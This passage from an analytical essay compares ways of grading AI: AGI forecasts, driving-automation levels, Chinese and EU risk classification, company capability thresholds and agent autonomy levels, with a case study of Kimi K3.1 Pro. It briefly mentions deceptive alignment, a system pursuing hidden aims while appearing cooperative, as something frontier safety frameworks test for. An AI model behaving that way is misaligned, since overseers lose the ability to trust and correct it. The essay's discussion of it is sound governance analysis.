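Other forecasters use other milestones. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two more forecasts, one from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* and one from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters.

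| Forecaster | Milestone | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
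| LEAP panel | AGI | Beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | Median of 2050 |
| Benaich | AGI | No definition | 2027 |

The dates range from 2027 to 2050, but the forecasters disagree less than that range suggests. Legg's milestone is much easier to reach than LEAP's, which includes a limit on cost. LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

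Some of these definitions are easier to apply than others. LEAP's includes numbers, although someone still has to list the tasks and find the experts. The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between its AI and human researchers, a choice it may never face because it can keep both. Outsiders would have to infer the preference from evidence such as how much AI speeds up research. The link between trends and milestones is also uncertain. An earlier milestone of the AI Futures Project is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they don't know what time horizon this milestone corresponds to, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers.

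### Forecasts that people have scored

Forecasters who use a definite measure can find out that they were wrong, and several have. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. In November, Faisal reported a time horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the upper edge of Cotra's original range, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

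In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in response to new data.

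Most other people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months mostly took between six and 18 months.

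Lee shows how much a prediction's score depends on its wording. Benaich's report grades its own predictions every year, and a prediction with several conditions counts as correct only if all of them hold. Of last year's ten predictions, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so in a year's time its author and its critics could both claim to have been right.

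A forecast that AI will reach grade 5 by 2027 would have the same problem, because people who disagree about whether a mechanical process can create would score the forecast differently on the same evidence. Cotra was nearly right, but a forecaster using this scale couldn't be, because it has no step between a creation score of zero and a score above zero.

Forecasting a result instead of a grade fixes this problem. For example, "By the end of 2027, an AI system will prove the Hodge conjecture and a proof checker will accept the proof" is a claim about creation that anyone can check, and it doesn't depend on the other six grades.

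## Whether levels help to govern AI

A badly chosen level can do more damage in a law than in a forecast, because the law may leave a dangerous system unsupervised or impose duties on a harmless one. Before a regulator can attach a duty to a level, inspectors need a way to tell which systems have reached it. The level also has to track something that matters to the law, either the harm a system can do or who is responsible for preventing it. And it has to remain a reliable measure once companies have a financial reason to get their systems graded above or below it.

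The seven-grade scale is weakest at identifying harmful systems. In May 2017, a month before Liu and colleagues' paper came out, the malicious program WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. WannaCry took in data, displayed a ransom demand and followed fixed instructions. It would stop at the third of the five questions and get grade 2, the same as the old washing machine. That grade is correct under the scale's rules because WannaCry didn't learn or invent anything. But a regulator who supervised everything from grade 3 upward would have inspected the home computers it attacked and not WannaCry itself.

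### Driving automation

Driving automation is the strongest case for levels. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels in its document J3016, and China's national standard GB/T 40429-2021 has the same six under slightly different names.

| Level | Chinese standard's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | When the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emergency assistance | Driver | Driver | Driver |
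| 1 | Partial driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Combined driver assistance | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditionally automated driving | System | System | A person takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Highly automated driving | System | System | System, under limited conditions |
| 5 | Fully automated driving | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

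The column on watching the road follows J3016. In the Chinese standard, the driver and the system instead share that task at levels 0 to 2, which makes some sense because even an automatic emergency brake has to detect obstacles.

The legally important line is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2 a person is driving, however much the car does, while from level 3 the system is driving whenever it is switched on. Germany wrote this distinction into its Road Traffic Act in 2017, so a driver using such a system may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. Shenzhen's rules on intelligent vehicles, in force since August 2022, also cover liability. If an automated car with a driver is at fault in a crash, the driver pays. If the car is fully automated and has no driver, the owner or manager pays and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect.

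These levels are useful because they describe a division of labor between the driver and the system, which helps a court determine who was supposed to be watching the road. They don't measure intelligence. Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, not on a measurement. SAE also cautions that a higher level doesn't mean better technology. A level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around a campus at 15 km/h may have simpler software than a level 2 car that handles city traffic under supervision.

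A car's automation level doesn't measure its safety, since an unsafe level 4 car is still level 4. China is preparing a separate mandatory safety standard. According to Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026), it contains technical requirements for automated driving systems and methods for inspecting the manufacturer's safety file and running confirmation tests. The proposed starting date is 1 July 2027.

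Letting manufacturers assign the level gives them a way to avoid regulation. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles apply from level 3 upward. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its "Full Self-Driving" software for city streets was level 2, because the driver has to supervise it, and so those rules didn't cover it. This was correct by SAE's definition, but the product's name suggested level 4 or 5 to customers. Because the software was classed as level 2, Tesla didn't have to file the reports that other developers did on how often people took over from the software. Carmakers also advertise "level 2+", which isn't a level in J3016.

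At Level 3 of driving automation, drivers can stop paying attention but must then take control within seconds when needed, which people do badly. Some carmakers decided to skip this level for that reason.

Lawmakers may not need numbered levels. The central test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is whether a car can drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. If it can, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The Act keeps the distinction between levels 2 and 3, where responsibility shifts away from the driver, but none of the distinctions between other levels.

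### How China grades AI risk

Chinese officials do use a system's level of intelligence as a criterion for risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 grades risk by that level, the nature of the application and the scale of use. The standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response center released the framework in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's Internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that it isn't binding, but that China tends to turn such guidance into technical standards quickly. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

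The result depends on the other two factors as well as intelligence. A very capable model that answers visitors' questions in one museum could pose less risk than a weaker one that sets insulin doses in a thousand hospitals.

TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide for organizations that use AI, shows how a grade would be used in practice. An organization first identifies the risks of its planned application, then sets a safety grade based on the setting and the level of intelligence. Next, it assesses the maturity of each developer's and operator's safety work, which must be at least as high as the application's grade. A company that falls short has to improve or be replaced.

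The guide also calls for safety tests every year. If the setting, the level of intelligence or the scale of the service changes markedly, the organization must check whether its safety design still works, and return to the planning stage if it doesn't. This is a sensible use of a level, because a rise in intelligence triggers a check without deciding its result. But the guide's glossary defines 14 terms and not "level of intelligence", so honest assessors could disagree about whether an upgrade had changed it markedly.

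TC260 went further in a draft national standard released on 15 July 2026. China Briefing, a business publication, describes a two-step procedure. The first step sorts an application by its setting, its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its "intelligence capabilities", meaning how capable and autonomous it is. The second assigns one of five grades based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The strictest result decides the overall grade, so safety in other respects can't offset one serious danger. Comments are open until 13 September 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, so the details may still change.

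Standards of this kind are usually voluntary, but China Briefing notes that regulators often use them as the benchmark for binding laws. The publication already advises companies to design their products and human oversight around a target grade. A company might get a lower grade by having a doctor review each prescription, which is the kind of oversight the rule is meant to produce. But it might also relabel the same software from "autonomous control" to "decision support" while the doctor clicks "accept" all day without checking.

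TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principles for grading risk in an appendix and has another appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It warns in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control the speed and direction. If that is right, a system's level of intelligence may change several times between yearly tests.

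### Grades for phones, televisions and AI services

China also grades the intelligence of consumer devices, but for a different purpose. The new standards, GB/Z 177-2026, rate how well a product serves its user, so they are closer to the service IQ of 2017. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* reports that three government bodies launched them on 8 May 2026. Two parts set out the general framework and requirements, and seven more cover mobile devices, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones.

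The levels run from L1 to L4, and Xinhua gives their names as response, tool, assistance and collaboration. All devices share the four labels, but the tests and pass marks depend on the kind of device, so an L3 speaker needn't be able to do what an L3 phone does. The standards leave L4 for later, when the technology is more mature.

The first results came out on 17 July. Leikeji counts 66 products from 17 companies certified at L3, the highest level a product can currently reach. In the list that 凤凰网 published, Lenovo's expensive ThinkPad X1 Carbon has the same level as its cheaper E14. The label therefore can't help a shopper choose among the 66, and the seven-grade scale has the same problem at grade 5. The results also don't show that most devices on sale are L3, because companies commissioned the tests themselves and had little reason to submit a product they expected to fail.

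A device's level may soon affect whether it qualifies for support under a government trade-in program, which would give manufacturers a reason to design products to score well on the test. According to Xinhua, an industry ministry official said at the launch meeting that the ministry and other departments would apply the standards in the 2026 trade-in program for consumer goods and compile a catalogue of AI devices. The levels grade how intelligent a device is, so a phone with a high level can still leak its owner's messages. Zhang Linshan and Gong Piming (2026) call for graded requirements on data security and privacy in a commentary for the newspaper *Economic Daily*.

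A single overall level can hide weak security even when the standard covers security. The China Electronics Standardization Association (2019) published a model with five maturity levels for AI services. Each level is supposed to include all the requirements of the levels below, but a service's level is based on a weighted score. Assessors mark each item 1, 3 or 5, or 0 if the service lacks it, and a total of 4.5 or higher earns the top level.

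With the weights for smart-home services, security and privacy make up 12.5% of the total. A service with the lowest mark of 1 on every security item and 5 on everything else would therefore score

0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 5 = 4.5,

which is just enough for the top level. The descriptions for a mark of 1 include a service that can't ensure that outsiders aren't listening in, and encryption that developers or database managers can get around. For medical services, where security counts for 15%, the same marks give 4.4 and the second-highest level. A minimum mark for security, or the strictest-result rule in the 2026 draft, would prevent this.

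There is no sign that the seven-grade scale influenced any of these schemes. The 2019 model cites four vocabulary standards, and TC260's draft guide cites Chinese laws, national standards and a few international ones. SESEC reports that the device standards draw almost entirely on existing national standards. Zhang and Gong trace the background of their work to driving automation levels, tests of voice assistants and companies' own grades for AI models on phones. None of these documents sorts systems, as Liu and colleagues do, by whether they can take in, output, hold and create knowledge, although the regulators' term "level of intelligence" sounds similar to their grades.

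### Uses and computing power in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. People must be told that they are dealing with AI when they use some other systems, including chatbots, and most of the rest carry few obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies and authorities decide which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* summarizes the two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product or safety component that already falls under EU product law, or it can have a use on a list that includes education, employment, law enforcement, migration and the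 courts.

Under this approach, a language model that ranks job applicants is part of a high-risk system, while an equally intelligent model that suggests recipes is not, even if it is the same model. The classification depends on the potential harm, which is greater for a biased ranking that may damage someone's career than for a bad recipe. It is also fairly easy to apply, because providers have to state what their system is for. However, a provider can still describe a hiring tool as something less risky, and the Act has an exception for listed systems that don't pose a significant risk, which companies will interpret broadly.

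Classifying by use works badly for a general model, which has thousands of uses that its developer can't list. The Act presumes that such a model has capabilities that could cause large-scale harm if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and it is hard to fake without falsifying records.

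But computing power is only a stand-in for ability. A better training method can produce the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, and a small model can learn from a large one's answers. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold if evidence about the model warrants it. If a model is above the threshold, it is up to the provider to argue, with evidence, that it doesn't belong in that category.

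Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) object to sorting risks into tiers. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, they argue that tiers look clear on paper but work only if people can recognize and classify a risk in advance. They cite a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and died by suicide about two months later. His father has sued Google. In their account, the danger grew out of the relationship, and neither the chatbot's general ability nor its official purpose would have revealed it beforehand.

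They are right that a one-time classification misses this kind of harm, and regulators would need reports from actual use to find it. Their proposal is harder to put into law. They want people and AI systems to make adaptable ethical contracts, with software that monitors for "ethical friction" and suspends a conflict until people have discussed it. An inspector can check whether a hiring tool is on a list of high-risk uses, but checking for ethical friction would first require a definition that both a company and a court could apply.

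### Companies' capability thresholds

AI developers mostly test for particular dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (2025) sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The company tests how close its models are to each level and applies safeguards accordingly. A model can reach the threshold for helping with cyberattacks while staying far below the one for biological weapons, so the framework resembles a capability profile with a threshold for safeguards on each ability.

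California has also written this approach into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risks and how they assess whether a model has reached them. METR (2025) drew on that law and the EU's code of practice for a template safety framework, in which developers compare the results of a risk assessment with a set of risk tiers. They judge whether their safeguards are good enough for the measured risk before they continue development or release the model.

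Among the schemes discussed here, capability thresholds have the closest link to harm. They are weaker on independence, because the same company usually writes the threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means, all while waiting to launch a product. A low score may also mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't find the instructions or tools that bring it out.

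By late 2026 companies had added requirements that don't depend on a single threshold. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before release. It also introduces safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given situation. A threshold can prompt a safety case, but the company still has to show that its safeguards work.

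### Grading agents by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply the idea behind the driving levels to software agents. Their five levels describe what is left for the user to do:

1. Operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the two plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
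4. Approver: the agent works alone and stops only for risky steps or others that need permission.
5. Observer: the user can watch and switch the agent off.

(In Google DeepMind's scale of autonomy, "consultant" and "collaborator" are roles of the AI, so the same words there mean something different.)

Like Google DeepMind, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. They propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and surroundings. An inspector could check much of this directly by looking at when the software stops to ask for permission.

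The levels share a weakness with level 3 cars, which is that the person supervising can stop paying attention. A user whose agent asks for approval 200 times a day learns to approve without reading, and is then effectively an observer. The level also doesn't reflect what the agent can access. A level 5 agent that sorts holiday photos needs less supervision than a level 4 agent with the password to a company's bank account, so the certificate has to take the agent's environment into account.

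### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A Chinese model from October 2026 shows how much a general level can miss. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

An assessor using the 2017 scale would give both versions of the model the same grade. Both take in and put out knowledge, and other systems can use both over a network. The missing material doesn't affect whether the model's store of knowledge grows or whether the model creates.

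The risk did change, though how much depends on the attack. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Suppose an attack needs five steps in a row, each as likely to succeed as a task in the test, and the attacker gets one try at each. The chance of completing all five falls from about 61% to 35%. If the attacker can try each step twice and the tries are independent, the chance falls only from about 96% to 83%. Removing the material would therefore be a much greater hindrance to an attacker who has to avoid detection than to one who can keep trying.

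On 4 November the risk changed again, this time without any change to the model. Moonshot published the model's weights, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model where Moonshot can't monitor it or block an account. They can also train it further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

| Scheme | Removing the cyberattack material | Publishing the weights |
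|---|---|---|
| Seven-grade scale | Same grade | Same grade |
| EU computing threshold | Almost no effect on the computing used | Same figure |
| Capability threshold for hacking | A different result only if the line lies between 81% and 90.5% | Same score, but safeguards that rely on controlling access stop working |
| China's draft risk grading | Could lower the likelihood of harm | Could raise it |
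| Feng and colleagues' levels | Same level | Whoever runs the model can choose the level |

Only a scheme based on both a model's capabilities and how people can access it reflects both changes. The Chinese framework provides some basis for such a scheme. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, although its only countermeasure was to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from open models.

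### A level as a reason to test

A defender of general levels can accept all of this and still argue that a level could help decide which systems to test thoroughly, with any judgment based on the test results. Hospitals use temperature in a similar way. They check every patient's because it is easy to do and a fever is a reason to look further, even though it doesn't show whether the patient has flu or appendicitis.

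Some regulators already work this way. The EU uses a computing threshold. The first version of China's framework, from 2024, proposed registration for AI systems that serve particular industries or whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*.

The Kimi case partly supports the argument. Without the removal, the hacking score would have risen from 33% to 90.5% from one model to the next. If the new model was also much better in general, a rule requiring tests after any large general improvement would have revealed the jump, even if no one had suspected hacking in particular. The rule would also have rightly applied to the version that Moonshot released, which still scored 81%, far above the old model.

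A level used to trigger testing can be crude, but it must be easy to determine and miss few dangerous systems. Too many false alarms would overwhelm the testers. The seven-grade scale is a poor trigger. A trigger at grade 5 would send every cheap assistant with a memory file for testing if machines can create, and none if they can't. A trigger at grade 3 or 4 would include most phones and websites and still miss WannaCry. A score on a broad set of current tests would be better, as long as regulators also order tests for narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as software for designing viruses, which might do badly on every general test.
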